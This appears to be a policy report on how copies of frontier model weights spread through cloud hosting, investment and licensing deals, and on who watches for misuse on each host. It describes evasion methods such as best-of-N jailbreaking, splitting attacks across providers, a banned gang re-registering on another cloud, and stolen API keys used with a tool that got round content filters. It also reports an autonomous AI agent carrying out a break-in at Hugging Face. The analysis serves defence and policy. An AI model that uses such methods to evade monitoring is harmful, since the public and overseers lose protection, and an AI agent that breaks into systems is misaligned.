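The importance of the finding depends on which firm made the plan. The plan would not be very surprising if the firm was Microsoft, which already had broad rights to OpenAI's technology. If it was Amazon or Google, a company that invests in Anthropic and hosts Claude was preparing to use Claude to improve a competing model. The published study does not establish which firm it was or whether the firm carried out the plan.

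#### Rights over the timing of releases

In at least one partnership, the terms affected when the host would receive a model. The developer effectively could not release a new model on its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud, or reserve a substantially better model for its own service.

The parity term prevents a developer from luring a cloud firm's customers away with newer models, but it also removes an option that is useful for safety. A developer unsure about a new model might prefer to run it only on its own service for a month, where it can watch for misuse and change the safeguards quickly. Under the term, it would have to release the model on both its own service and the cloud firm's, or on neither. This information is more than two years old, and the firms have renegotiated their deals since, so the term may no longer be in force.

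### Amazon's investment in OpenAI

Amazon's 2026 deal with OpenAI shows how a company can invest in an AI developer before it has any right to host the developer's models. In February Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion, with $15 billion at the start and the rest subject to conditions. OpenAI agreed to use Amazon's chips and to let Amazon distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses that run AI agents.

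At the time, Microsoft's exclusive rights still required ordinary requests to OpenAI's models to run on Azure. Amazon could therefore own part of OpenAI and sell one of its products without hosting the models behind OpenAI's main interface. Copies of those models could reach Amazon's machines only after OpenAI and Microsoft amended their contract in April, and Amazon now sells OpenAI's models through Bedrock.

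### Apple and Gemini

In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base the next generation of Apple's models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. Apple's AI features would continue to run on its devices and on Private Cloud Compute, its servers for requests too demanding for a phone.

If Apple runs a version of Gemini on its own servers, it holds those weights. The announcement suggests this but does not confirm it, because "based on" can describe several arrangements. Apple might fine-tune a copy of Gemini, which would require the weights or at least a service for altering them. Or it might distil Gemini into a smaller model, which would require only Gemini's outputs and permission to train on them. Distillation would be a natural way to make the models on Apple's phones, which have to be small. The companies did not mention distillation in their announcement,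 or what Apple must do with its models if the agreement ends.

Google's ability to repair a fault depends on whether Apple serves a copy of Gemini or a model distilled from it. Google can supply a corrected copy and ask Apple to install it. A distilled model has different weights, so Apple would have to make and test its own correction. If the model runs on phones, the correction must also reach each device through a software update.

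### Licence-and-hire deals

In 2024 large technology firms began to license start-ups' technology and hire their leading staff without buying the companies. The FTC's staff noted three such deals: Microsoft with Inflection in March, Amazon with Adept in June and Google with Character.AI in August. Google made a similar deal with Windsurf, a developer of AI programming tools, in July 2025.

The licences differed in how clearly they covered models.

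| Deal | What the large firm reportedly licensed | Did it probably include weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | Inflection's models | Yes |
| Amazon and Adept | Adept's models, its technology for AI agents and some datasets | Yes |
| Google and Character.AI | Character.AI's models | Yes |
| Google and Windsurf | Some of Windsurf's technology | Unclear |

None of the firms published its licence. The "yes" answers assume that a licence to a model, in the ordinary sense, lets the licensee run it, since a firm with its own data centres would otherwise have little use for the licence. Windsurf's main product was software for programmers, much of which relied on other developers' models, so Google could have licensed something useful without receiving any weights.

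Even where weights changed hands, the buyer probably wanted the start-up's people more. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in the Character.AI deal, and the start-up's former chief executive, Noam Shazeer, became one of three people leading work on Gemini. Inflection's chief executive took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI division, and Adept's took over one of Amazon's AI units. Google, Microsoft and Amazon could all train larger models than these start-ups could, so they had more use for people who knew how to do it well.

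These deals spread the ability to make frontier models more than they spread existing frontier weights, but they can still complicate containment. The licences to Inflection's, Character.AI's and Windsurf's technology were non-exclusive, so each start-up kept its models and could license them again. Each also had to protect its files after losing many of its most experienced engineers. Within days of Windsurf's deal, another start-up, Cognition, bought what was left of the company, so both Cognition and the licensee had rights to Windsurf's technology.

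### Microsoft's licensed weights

In November 2026 Microsoft offered customers the right to adapt the weights of its own MAI models, provided they run the adapted models only inside Azure. Customers have more freedom than they would through an ordinary interface, because they can change the model itself, but they lack the main benefit of having a copy, which is being able to run it elsewhere.

The condition is also easier to enforce than a usage policy, because Microsoft owns the machines and can notice when a customer stops paying and shut the service down. The condition contains the weights better if customers cannot export the file, since a customer's dishonest employee then has no file to take. Otherwise, the condition is only a promise, and Microsoft would have to discover a breach before it could act.

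### Whether investment spreads control

The FTC's documents show how investment and hosting are linked. Cloud firms invested in developers that committed to spend a large part of the money on the investor's cloud. At least one firm publicly described the investment and the cloud contract as separate decisions, but internal documents suggested that several firms saw them as connected. One put the prospect of a large cloud commitment first in its list of reasons for the partnership. An investment can therefore bring a model onto the investor's machines through the accompanying cloud contract.

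But firms also commonly host models without investing in their developers. Microsoft told investors in 2024 that its Azure catalogue had nearly 1,700 models, and it had not bought shares in most of their developers. Conversely, Amazon agreed in February to buy a stake in OpenAI before it could host OpenAI's main models.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined several of these deals under merger law. It asked whether the larger firm had gained "material influence", the lowest level of control that can bring a deal under review. Its answers did not track the sums invested:

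| Deal | What the CMA decided |
|---|---|
| Google and Anthropic | Google had not gained material influence |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Anthropic's UK business was too small for the merger rules to apply, so the CMA did not need to rule on influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Microsoft had material influence from 2019 but had not gone on to gain outright control |
| Microsoft and Inflection | The hiring and licence together counted as a merger, which the CMA allowed because it did not expect harm to competition |

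Google had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic without gaining influence over it as the CMA defines the term. Microsoft's deal with Inflection did not change who owned the company, but the CMA treated it as a merger because Inflection's staff and their knowledge had moved to Microsoft. That finding fits the other evidence on what licence-and-hire deals transfer.

But the CMA's test was about who could steer a company's commercial policy, and a firm can possess a model's weights without that power. Google sold access to Claude through its cloud before and after the CMA cleared the partnership. The decision is good evidence that Google did not direct Anthropic's business, but it does not show how many copies of Claude were on Google's machines or how well Google protected them.

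Developers transfer copies of model weights, and rights to them, through hosting, distribution or licensing contracts, whether or not the host also owns shares in the developer. Share stakes get most of the attention because companies must report them to investors and competition authorities can review them. A hosting contract can place a frontier model in another firm's data centre without triggering a report or a review.

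## Who runs the copies and who watches for misuse

Running a model requires a copy of its weights, so public documentation of the services that offer a model helps identify who holds its weights, even where the contracts are secret. AWS and Google both run copies of Claude, and Microsoft and AWS both run OpenAI's GPT models. The firm that runs a copy usually also looks for misuse, although the developer knows the model better.

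### The outside hosts

The table covers Claude, GPT, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and Microsoft's MAI. Unqualified entries are based on a published account of that particular service, while those marked "probably" are inferred from general terms or older statements.

| Model and service | Who operates the serving software | Who can read prompts | Who runs misuse detection | Who can cut off a user |
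|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS staff, for flagged Fable traffic | AWS | AWS |
| Claude on Google Cloud, "Google managed" | Google | Google staff, for flagged traffic; Anthropic's access is disputed | Google, with Anthropic for Fable and Mythos | Google |
| Claude on AWS or Google Cloud, Anthropic-run versions | Anthropic | Anthropic staff, for flagged traffic | Anthropic | Anthropic; probably the cloud firm too |
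| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic staff, for flagged traffic | Anthropic | Probably Anthropic and Microsoft |
| GPT on Microsoft Azure | Microsoft | Probably Microsoft staff, for flagged traffic | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| GPT on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS's automated systems; no human review announced | AWS | AWS |
| GPT on Google Cloud | Probably Google | Google staff, for flagged traffic | Google and OpenAI | Google |
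| Grok on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | Probably nobody in normal use | Probably AWS | AWS |
| Grok in Microsoft Foundry | Probably Microsoft | Unknown | Probably Microsoft | Probably Microsoft |
| Gemini on Apple's servers | Probably Apple, if it has a copy | Unknown | Unknown | Probably Apple |
| Gemini in customers' own data centres | Probably the customer or a contractor | Probably the customer | Unknown | Probably the customer |
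| MAI | No known outside host; Microsoft runs it in Azure | Unknown | Probably Microsoft | Microsoft |

AWS and Google each sell Claude in two ways. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, AWS operates the software and processes the data on Bedrock. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic does both, and AWS handles sign-in and billing. Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* describes the same division at Google. A customer could easily mistake one arrangement for the other.

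OpenAI's models have spread to other cloud providers since Microsoft lost its exclusive licence in April 2026. AWS has monitoring rules for them on Bedrock, and Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* covers four families of GPT models. Google does not say there whether it or OpenAI runs the servers. At least three firms (OpenAI, Microsoft and AWS) therefore hold GPT weights, and Google is probably a fourth.

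There is less evidence on Grok. AWS offers it to US government customers in GovCloud, an isolated part of its cloud, under what it calls "zero operator access". Microsoft announced in May 2025 that it would host Grok 3. Microsoft states that it manages the hosting and processes the data for models it sells this way from its catalogue, but these terms are general and not specific to Grok.

Google and Microsoft have their own clouds, so they have less reason to use anyone else's. However, Google announced in 2025 that customers could run Gemini on hardware in their own buildings through Google Distributed Cloud, even without a connection to Google. Those customers hold a copy of the model, and Google may not be able to see how they use it.

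Most of the table describes what firms permit themselves to do, which may differ from what they actually do. AWS writes that it "may suspend" customers, but its rules do not show how often or how quickly it does so. Large customers can also negotiate private terms. By default, Google exempts customers with a master agreement from prompt logging for its ordinary models, so some of the heaviest users may be monitored the least.

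Classified deployments are the largest gap. Anthropic cannot see the Department of War's prompts, so any monitoring would fall to the department, its contractors or its cloud providers. It is not publicly known whether any of them monitor for misuse.

### Claude in Microsoft Foundry

Accounts differ on who hosts Claude in Foundry, Microsoft's catalogue of AI models, mainly because the service changed in June 2026. Before then, Anthropic hosted the models on its own systems. A copy of Microsoft's April terms describes an interface to a model that Anthropic "hosts and manages", and an answer on Microsoft Learn in May gave the same account.

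At the end of June, Microsoft and Anthropic added a version that runs in Azure. Microsoft states that "inference is processed in Azure" and that "Anthropic operates the inference", so Anthropic runs the service on Microsoft's hardware. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* confirms that Anthropic operates both versions.

Customers can run several Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models on Azure, but Anthropic serves the more capable Fable and Mythos models only from what it calls its own infrastructure, which may include machines rented from other firms. Foundry therefore does not require Anthropic to put its most capable models on Azure.

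Some customers prefer to have Microsoft run the models. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) quotes a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, forbids using Claude through Foundry because of how the service handles data. A German engineer commented that OpenAI's models are much easier to get approved because Microsoft runs them itself. These customers worry about privacy and where their data goes, and the arrangements they prefer are ones in which the developer cannot watch for misuse.

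### How misuse detection works

When Anthropic runs the service, each request comes through an account that Anthropic administers. Its real-time safeguards are programs called classifiers. They can block an exchange or, with Fable 5, send a risky request about a subject such as biology or cybersecurity to Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

For its most capable models, Anthropic also normally keeps every prompt and answer for 30 days so that automated systems can compare them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. Hundreds of variations from the same account are hard to mistake for anything but an attack, even if any one of them might look like just an odd question. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also consist of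 many requests that each look harmless.

If the systems flag a conversation, one of a small group of approved reviewers can read it, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic can then ban the account, search its other accounts for the same pattern and improve the classifiers.

On Bedrock, these steps depend on AWS, and what AWS stores varies by model. It normally keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its staff may review what the classifiers flag. For OpenAI's closed models, it keeps only the flagged traffic, which automated systems analyse. It keeps none of the traffic to Claude Opus 4.8, according to AWS's *Data retention*, so it cannot compare requests later.

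AWS can suspend a customer from one model or from all of Bedrock, but it does not share the stored prompts and answers with the developer.

Google Cloud logs all traffic to Claude Fable and Mythos and to the four GPT families for up to 30 days, unless the developer has approved an exemption. "Google and Model Providers" run automated tools on the logs, and Google's employees review what the tools flag and decide on suspensions. This lets Anthropic and OpenAI apply what they know about their models while Google keeps operational control.

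#### What the developer misses

A developer that cannot see a host's traffic has trouble linking related misuse across services. If an attacker splits a campaign between Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Anthropic's own service, each firm might see only a fragment that looks harmless.

The developer also cannot search past traffic on a partner's platform itself. If Anthropic discovers a new wording that defeats Claude's safeguards, it can search its own stored traffic to find out who has already used it, but it must ask AWS to search Bedrock traffic. If AWS has stored nothing, neither firm can find out who used the wording on Bedrock. Anthropic cannot use misuse that only AWS sees to train safer models unless AWS reports it.

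This could affect a lot of traffic. More than 100,000 customers run Claude on Bedrock, according to Anthropic figures that TechInformed reported.

A host such as AWS, however, knows how a customer pays and which of its other services the customer uses. It might notice that an account asking Claude for malicious code also rents servers that are attacking other companies, while Anthropic would see only the request for code. The two firms could detect more together than alone, but Bedrock's promise to keep prompts from developers limits what they can share.

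### A banned user moves to a cloud reseller

Suppose a criminal gang uses Claude through Anthropic's own service to write malicious code and draft ransom demands. Anthropic's systems link the requests, a reviewer confirms the misuse, and Anthropic closes the account. The gang then opens an AWS account with a new company name and payment card, and selects Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock.

Anthropic's ban closed one account on one service, and AWS's published rules include no process for developers to send it lists of banned customers. The companies may have a private arrangement, but the gang could get past a simple list with its new name and card. Claude's trained-in safeguards and any real-time filters still apply on Bedrock, but the gang has already learned which wordings get past some of them. Because AWS stores no Opus 4.8 traffic, it has to catch the gang from individual requests.

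If the gang chose Fable 5.1 instead, AWS could compare up to 30 days of traffic and find the pattern that Anthropic found, but it would have to do so without the evidence from the first account. If AWS then suspended the gang, the gang could try again through Google Cloud.

Foundry would be a worse choice for the gang because Anthropic operates Claude there. If the customer's settings let Anthropic keep the traffic, it could recognise the same code, targets or phrasing behind the new name. A developer is therefore probably better at catching people it has banned when it runs the service itself.

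AWS and Anthropic could reduce the difference without sharing customers' prompts. Anthropic could send AWS the payment details and network addresses of banned accounts and describe how the attackers worked. That would catch careless attackers, though probably not a gang with several stolen identities.

### Stolen access to Azure OpenAI

An attacker can also steal access from a legitimate customer instead of opening an account. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia over this kind of theft from Azure OpenAI, its service for running OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft's complaint, they took paying customers' API keys, the secret codes that identify a customer's software. They then built a tool called de3u, which let other people generate images with OpenAI's DALL-E model and helped them get round Microsoft's content filters.

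Microsoft had discovered the misuse of the keys in July 2024. It cancelled the group's access, and the court allowed it to seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four people in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam whom it accused of developing the tools.

OpenAI had trained the image model, but Microsoft brought the case. Microsoft had the server records and the relationship with the customers whose keys were stolen, and the group had used its computers without permission. The case is good evidence that a host will enforce rules on another firm's model against intruders who steal from its customers and use its computers without paying. It is weaker evidence that a host will act against paying customers who misuse the model, because the host loses revenue when it suspends them.

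### Claude Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock

Before June 2026, AWS promised Bedrock customers that model developers would never see their prompts. The promise helped companies get Bedrock through their legal and security reviews, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026).

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of it with fewer safeguards for a small group of vetted customers. AWS offered both on Bedrock the same day, but on different terms from earlier models. To use either one, customers had to turn on a setting, "provider_data_share", that let AWS share their prompts and answers with Anthropic. Anthropic required 30 days' retention and human review. AWS warned that the data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary".

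#### The companies' reasons and the objections

Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule on every platform that offered the new models, including its own. Its reason was that the models were much more capable, including at tasks useful to attackers, and that some attacks can be detected only by looking across many requests. AWS described the rule as Anthropic's requirement, gave the same reason, and said Anthropic would require the same for future models of similar or greater capability.

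Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, made the most detailed criticism. He argued that Bedrock's whole value was its neutral position between companies and model developers, and that without this it was Anthropic's own service "with fewer features". A company that had chosen Bedrock to keep its data from developers now had to treat Anthropic as another firm handling that data, which could mean new contracts and a new legal review. European customers also worried that US authorities could demand the stored data from Anthropic.

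Farris also objected to how AWS introduced the change. AWS gave security teams no warning, and a single command could turn on sharing for a whole account. At launch, AWS published instructions for turning sharing on, but its guidance on blocking it across an organisation came later. This criticism holds even if Anthropic was right to want the data, since AWS could have announced the controls before the models launched.

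Microsoft had concerns too, although it invests in Anthropic and sells Claude. It limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the retention rule, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*, which cited Reuters and The Verge.

AWS and Anthropic also gave different accounts of where the data would be. AWS wrote that the data would leave AWS's boundary, while Anthropic wrote that data from Bedrock "stays in AWS". Farris suggested that both could be right if AWS stored the data and Anthropic's systems and reviewers read it there. Google's and Anthropic's accounts conflict in a similar way, as Google Cloud tells Fable 5 customers that they must enable sharing with Anthropic, but Anthropic says the data stays in Google's cloud. Misuse detection depends more on whether Anthropic can analyse the data than on where it is stored.

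In practice, the original terms lasted three days. On June 12, Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw both models from all users because of a US government export-control directive. The companies have not disclosed how much customer data, if any, Anthropic received in that time.

#### Monitoring moves to AWS, then to customers

When Fable 5.1 launched on September 1, customers needed a different setting, "aws_review", according to HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, a copy of AWS's announcement. AWS now keeps and reviews the data without sharing it with Anthropic. AWS still accepts the June setting, which it calls "legacy", but states that choosing it no longer causes any data sharing.

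Anthropic announced a further change the same day. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets eligible customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems look for misuse across many requests and send warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including large banks, because many regulated companies found its June rule difficult to accept. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, The Stack reported.

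| Terms for Claude on Bedrock | Who stores the traffic | Who reviews flagged traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models, such as Opus 4.8 | Nobody | Nobody |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Anthropic or AWS (accounts conflict) | Anthropic |
| Fable 5 and 5.1, since September 2026 | AWS | AWS |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, if it chooses | The customer |

The new system is well suited to threats the customer wants to catch, such as a stolen key or a dishonest employee. It is much weaker if the customer is the attacker, because the warnings go to the customer. Anthropic reduces this risk by deciding which organisations are eligible. Anthropic's *Covered Models* also states that real-time classifiers and Anthropic's enforcement systems still apply to all traffic.

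The system was not ready when Anthropic announced it, so eligible Bedrock customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no retention until December 31, 2026. Until then, neither AWS nor Anthropic will have any stored traffic from these customers to search for the slow, scattered attacks that Anthropic cited as its reason for the June rule.

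## Whether more holders mean more leaks: the calculation and the record

At least three firms hold the weights of OpenAI's GPT models, and AWS and Google both have copies of Claude. Each firm has to guard its copies against outsiders and its own staff. A leak occurs when the weights reach someone whom no party to the deal authorised. A new holder therefore raises the chance of a leak, unless its arrival makes another copy safer. How much the chance rises depends mainly on how careful the new holder is.

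### The basic calculation

Suppose that holder i has a probability pᵢ of leaking the weights in a given year. Suppose also that the holders' leaks are independent, so a leak at one firm makes a leak at another neither more nor less likely. Holder i gets through the year without a leak with probability 1 − pᵢ. Multiplying these terms gives the chance that every holder does so, and the chance of at least one leak is the remainder:

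P(at least one leak) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The risks in the table are illustrative, because there are no reliable public estimates for real firms.

| Holders and their yearly risks | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance of a leak in five years |
|---|---|---|
| One holder at 1% | 1% | 4.9% |
| Three holders at 1% each | 2.97% | 14.0% |
| Two holders at 0.5% each and one at 5% | 5.9% | 26.4% |

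When each holder's yearly risk of a leak is small, the combined yearly risk is close to the sum of the individual risks. Three holders at 1 percent each give almost 3 percent, and a fourth would add nearly another point. The five-year figures matter because nobody can undo a leak. They matter most for a model that would still be dangerous in five years, and less for one that free models will soon overtake.

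In the last row, nearly all the risk comes from the careless firm, whose own risk is 5 percent. Halving the risk at both careful firms would lower the yearly total only from 5.9 to 5.5 percent, while halving it at the careless firm would lower the total to 3.5 percent. A developer with one careless host therefore reduces the risk far more by making that host improve, or by taking the weights back, than by improving its own defences.

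### Shared suppliers and shared attackers

In practice, leaks at different holders are not independent. AI developers and cloud firms buy some of the same software and hire some of the same contractors, so one break-in at a supplier could expose several of them.

Sharing a supplier lowers the chance of at least one leak if each holder's total risk stays the same. Suppose three holders each have a yearly risk of 1 percent, and half of that risk comes from a break-in at a shared supplier that would expose all three copies. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 2 percent, compared with 2.97 percent if the risks were independent, because some of the leaks coincide. One stolen copy is as useful to a thief as three, so leaks that coincide do less harm than the same number of leaks in different years.

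But that result assumes that sharing a supplier leaves each holder's own risk at 1 percent. A supplier with a route into several AI firms is a more valuable target, so attackers will spend more on breaking into it, which raises each customer's risk. If the supplier works for competing developers, a single break-in could also expose several different models.

Shared attackers cause a different problem. A thief who wants a particular model needs only one copy and can choose the easiest to reach, so one holder's risk depends on the others' defences. If a developer improves its security, a determined attacker may turn to its cloud host, and the total risk falls by less than the formula predicts. Attackers can also choose among many methods. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND study (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), lists 38 distinct ways to steal weights, from bribing employees to tampering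 with hardware.

AI makes it easier to attack every holder of a model's weights. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a website where developers publish model weights, disclosed a break-in that it said an autonomous AI agent had carried out from start to finish. DW reported that the agent came from OpenAI, which said the incident involved several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not yet released. Most weights on Hugging Face are free to download, so the incident is weak evidence about how well firms guard closed models. But someone with an agent this capable could run it against every holder of a model at once, while a human team has to choose its targets.

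### What each holder has reason to spend

The formula takes each firm's risk as given, but firms choose how much to spend on reducing it. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) studies this choice for firms whose safety depends partly on one another. In its first example, an airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that does not.

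Kunreuther and Heal's reasoning also applies to weights. Suppose a security measure lowers a holder's own yearly risk of leaking the weights by d, and the holder would lose L if they leaked from anywhere. The measure helps only if no other holder leaks, since otherwise the weights are already out. If q is the chance that some other holder leaks, the measure is worth d × L × (1 − q) a year. A firm that expects the others to be careless therefore has less reason to be careful itself. They found that identical firms can often end up in either of two stable outcomes, one where all invest in protection and one where none do. In some situations, the incentive to invest falls towards zero as the number of unprotected firms grows.

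That bleak result probably does not describe the holders of frontier weights. Suppose a measure costs $20 million a year and halves a 1 percent annual risk of a leak that would do $10 billion of harm. It prevents $50 million of expected harm a year, so a firm that would bear all the harm should buy it. If two other holders each have a 1 percent risk, the measure is still worth $49 million a year to that firm. The others' combined risk would have to exceed 60 percent before the measure was worth less to the firm than it costs.

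The share of the harm that the firm bears matters much more. If it would bear only a tenth of the $10 billion, the measure saves it $5 million a year but costs it $20 million. The firm will then turn down a measure that is clearly worthwhile for society, even if every other holder is careful. In this example, the measure pays for itself only if the firm bears at least 40 percent of the harm.

A developer bears a large share of the commercial harm from a leak, because competitors could then sell its main product. Anthropic's behaviour fits this. It disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed the main training phase of a new frontier model to strengthen its defences against weight theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). It also warned there that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors.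 A month's delay probably costs such a company far more than $20 million.

A host's losses are less direct. It might lose customers and its contract with the developer, and it might owe damages, depending on the contract and the law. A host that has invested in the developer could also lose part of its investment. If a leak cut the value of Amazon's $238.7 billion investment in Anthropic by 2 percent, Amazon would lose about $4.8 billion. The $20 million measure would then save Amazon about $24 million a year in expected losses, which is just enough to justify it, but a host without a stake would not have this reason to pay for it.

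None of the firms bears much of the harm a stolen model does to outsiders, such as the victims of a criminal who uses it to hack hospitals. So even a developer that guards its weights well for commercial reasons may spend less on security than the public would want.

#### The weakest link

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) examines how people provide things that benefit a whole group. Under a weakest-link rule, everyone gets the level of the lowest contribution. Hirshleifer's example was a low-lying island where each resident maintains a stretch of sea wall, and the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. Under a best-shot rule, only the highest contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for the same vaccine.

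The weakest-link rule roughly applies when one holder guards its copy of the model much less well than the rest, as in the last row of the table. If all the holders are about equally careful, their risks add up and each one's effort matters.

People often cooperate well under a weakest-link rule. In laboratory experiments for *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer found the least free riding (relying on others' contributions without making one's own) under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. This makes sense, because a person who neglects their stretch of the flood wall floods their own house too.

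There are two reasons to expect holders of weights to cooperate less than the participants did. First, the participants moved in turn and could respond to what others had already contributed, whereas one cloud firm can't easily see how well another guards its copies. Second, a careless host may escape most of the harm from a leak. A developer could address both problems with a contract that lets it inspect the host's security and requires the host to pay a large sum if it loses the weights.

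### When any holder can loosen the safeguards

A holder can also do harm without a leak, by running the model with weaker safeguards than the developer would choose, and it may do so in good faith. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered a group whose members all want the best for everyone, and any of whom can take a step that affects them all. If each member acts on their own judgement, the group takes the step more often than it should, because the member with the most optimistic estimate of the results is the one who acts, and that estimate is likely to be too optimistic.

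*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar effect in auctions. The bidder who values the item most wins, and may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought it was worth less.

The same arithmetic applies to removing safeguards as to leaks. Suppose that removing a filter would be a mistake, and that each firm able to remove it has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe to do so. With five such firms, the chance that at least one removes the filter is 41 percent, even though none of them is more reckless than a single holder would be. Malicious users can then go to that firm, so the safeguards they face are those of the most permissive holder.

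The number of holders overstates this risk. A cloud firm that has agreed only to serve a model cannot retrain it without breaking its contract, so it may control only its own filters and its choice of customers. A licensee with fine-tuning rights, such as Microsoft, can alter the model. A firm can also restore a filter when it discovers its mistake, but it cannot undo a leak. Permissive hosting is most dangerous if it lets a user do something irreversible before the filter is restored.

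Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should give weight to what the rest of the group would decide. A contract could apply the principle by requiring a licensee to get the developer's consent before weakening a safeguard. The published terms of Microsoft's licence contain no such explicit requirement.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply published online, raises a serious objection to applying the principle widely. It points out that the 2016 paper concedes that history does not clearly support the principle. People who acted without general agreement have often been right, and a rule of waiting for others would have stopped them too. The objection is strongest where the group is overcautious or self-interested. For example, a developer might block security researchers from using its model because their findings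 would embarrass it, and a second holder that let them in would serve the public. The objection is weaker for a safeguard against helping people make biological weapons, where one wrong decision could kill many people and a few months' delay does little harm.

### Why more holders might still be safer

Defenders of these deals can reply that a large cloud firm may guard weights better than a young developer can. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have protected banks' and governments' data for years, and they can spread the cost of a large security staff over millions of customers.

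Whether storing weights with a more secure cloud firm lowers the total risk of a leak depends on whether the developer keeps its own copies. Suppose a young developer has a 3 percent yearly risk and a cloud firm 0.5 percent. If the developer gives the cloud firm a copy and keeps its own, the total rises to about 3.5 percent. A more secure cloud firm would add less risk, but the total would still rise. If the developer instead moves all its copies to the cloud, the total could fall to 0.5 percent. In practice it would fall less, because the developer's engineers would still need access to the weights. If there were a 1 percent chance each year that a thief used their logins to steal the weights, the total would be about 1.5 percent, half the original risk.

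Nevo and colleagues recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a limited number of closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. A single firm can have copies in many data centres, so the number of firms holding the weights does not show whether a developer has followed that advice. A careful host with three sites might be safer than a developer with a dozen loosely managed ones.

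There is some evidence that young developers make avoidable mistakes. In March 2026 Anthropic left draft material about an unreleased model in a data store that anyone could open. The files did not include weights, but the mistake was basic. Fortune (2026), which reported the exposure, noted that much older firms have made similar mistakes. In 2018 Apple published the names of new iPhones in a public file hours before their launch, and Google has accidentally put internal documents at public addresses.

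Large cloud firms have also had much more serious failures. In 2023 hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used one of the company's signing keys to forge logins and read senior US officials' email. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board later judged Microsoft's security culture inadequate. US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data-centre software to a personal account, and a jury convicted Ding in January 2026. Neither case involved model weights, but both show that having a large firm guard the weights is not enough to justify a very low value for pᵢ, particularly against a foreign intelligence service or a trusted employee.

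Another argument for several holders is that they limit one firm's power. If only the developer can run a model, it can raise prices, cut off a critic or favour its own products, and its customers cannot get the same model elsewhere. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) illustrates the value of having a copy. After a break-in, the company analysed the attack with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, so the attackers' data and the logins it contained never left the company.

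Most private deals provide much less independence than that. A cloud firm that may only serve a model would normally have to stop when its contract ends, and the hosts are among the most powerful companies in the world. A broad licence like Microsoft's limits the developer's power more, because the licensee can continue without the developer. But such a licence also lets the licensee loosen the safeguards, so it is hard for the public to gain that limit on the developer's power without risking weaker safeguards.

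### The known cases

Two well-known leaks of model weights predate the current cloud deals, and both came through people whom the developer had trusted with a copy or allowed to apply for one.

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights. It offered the weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the online forum 4chan, and copies spread too widely for Meta to recall them. Meta did not publicly identify the source. Its approval process had created many holders, most of whom had little to lose from a leak and no security staff. LLaMA is therefore a good example of how vetting can fail when there are many holders, but a poor guide to what happens when a developer gives weights to two or three cloud firms.

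The second leak involved something closer to a private deal. In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, and other users noticed that its answers resembled those of models from Mistral, a French developer. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an older model. The copy was compressed and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer recognise its work but does not stop anyone from running the model. Mensch suggested that the poster might credit Mistral and did not publicly demand the copy's removal.

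The weights leaked even though Mistral had supplied them only to "a few selected customers", all of them known business partners. The leak did Mistral little harm, since the model was old and the company was about to offer better ones. The customer's employee who leaked the weights may have known this, and might have been more careful with a model worth billions.

#### Claude Mythos Preview

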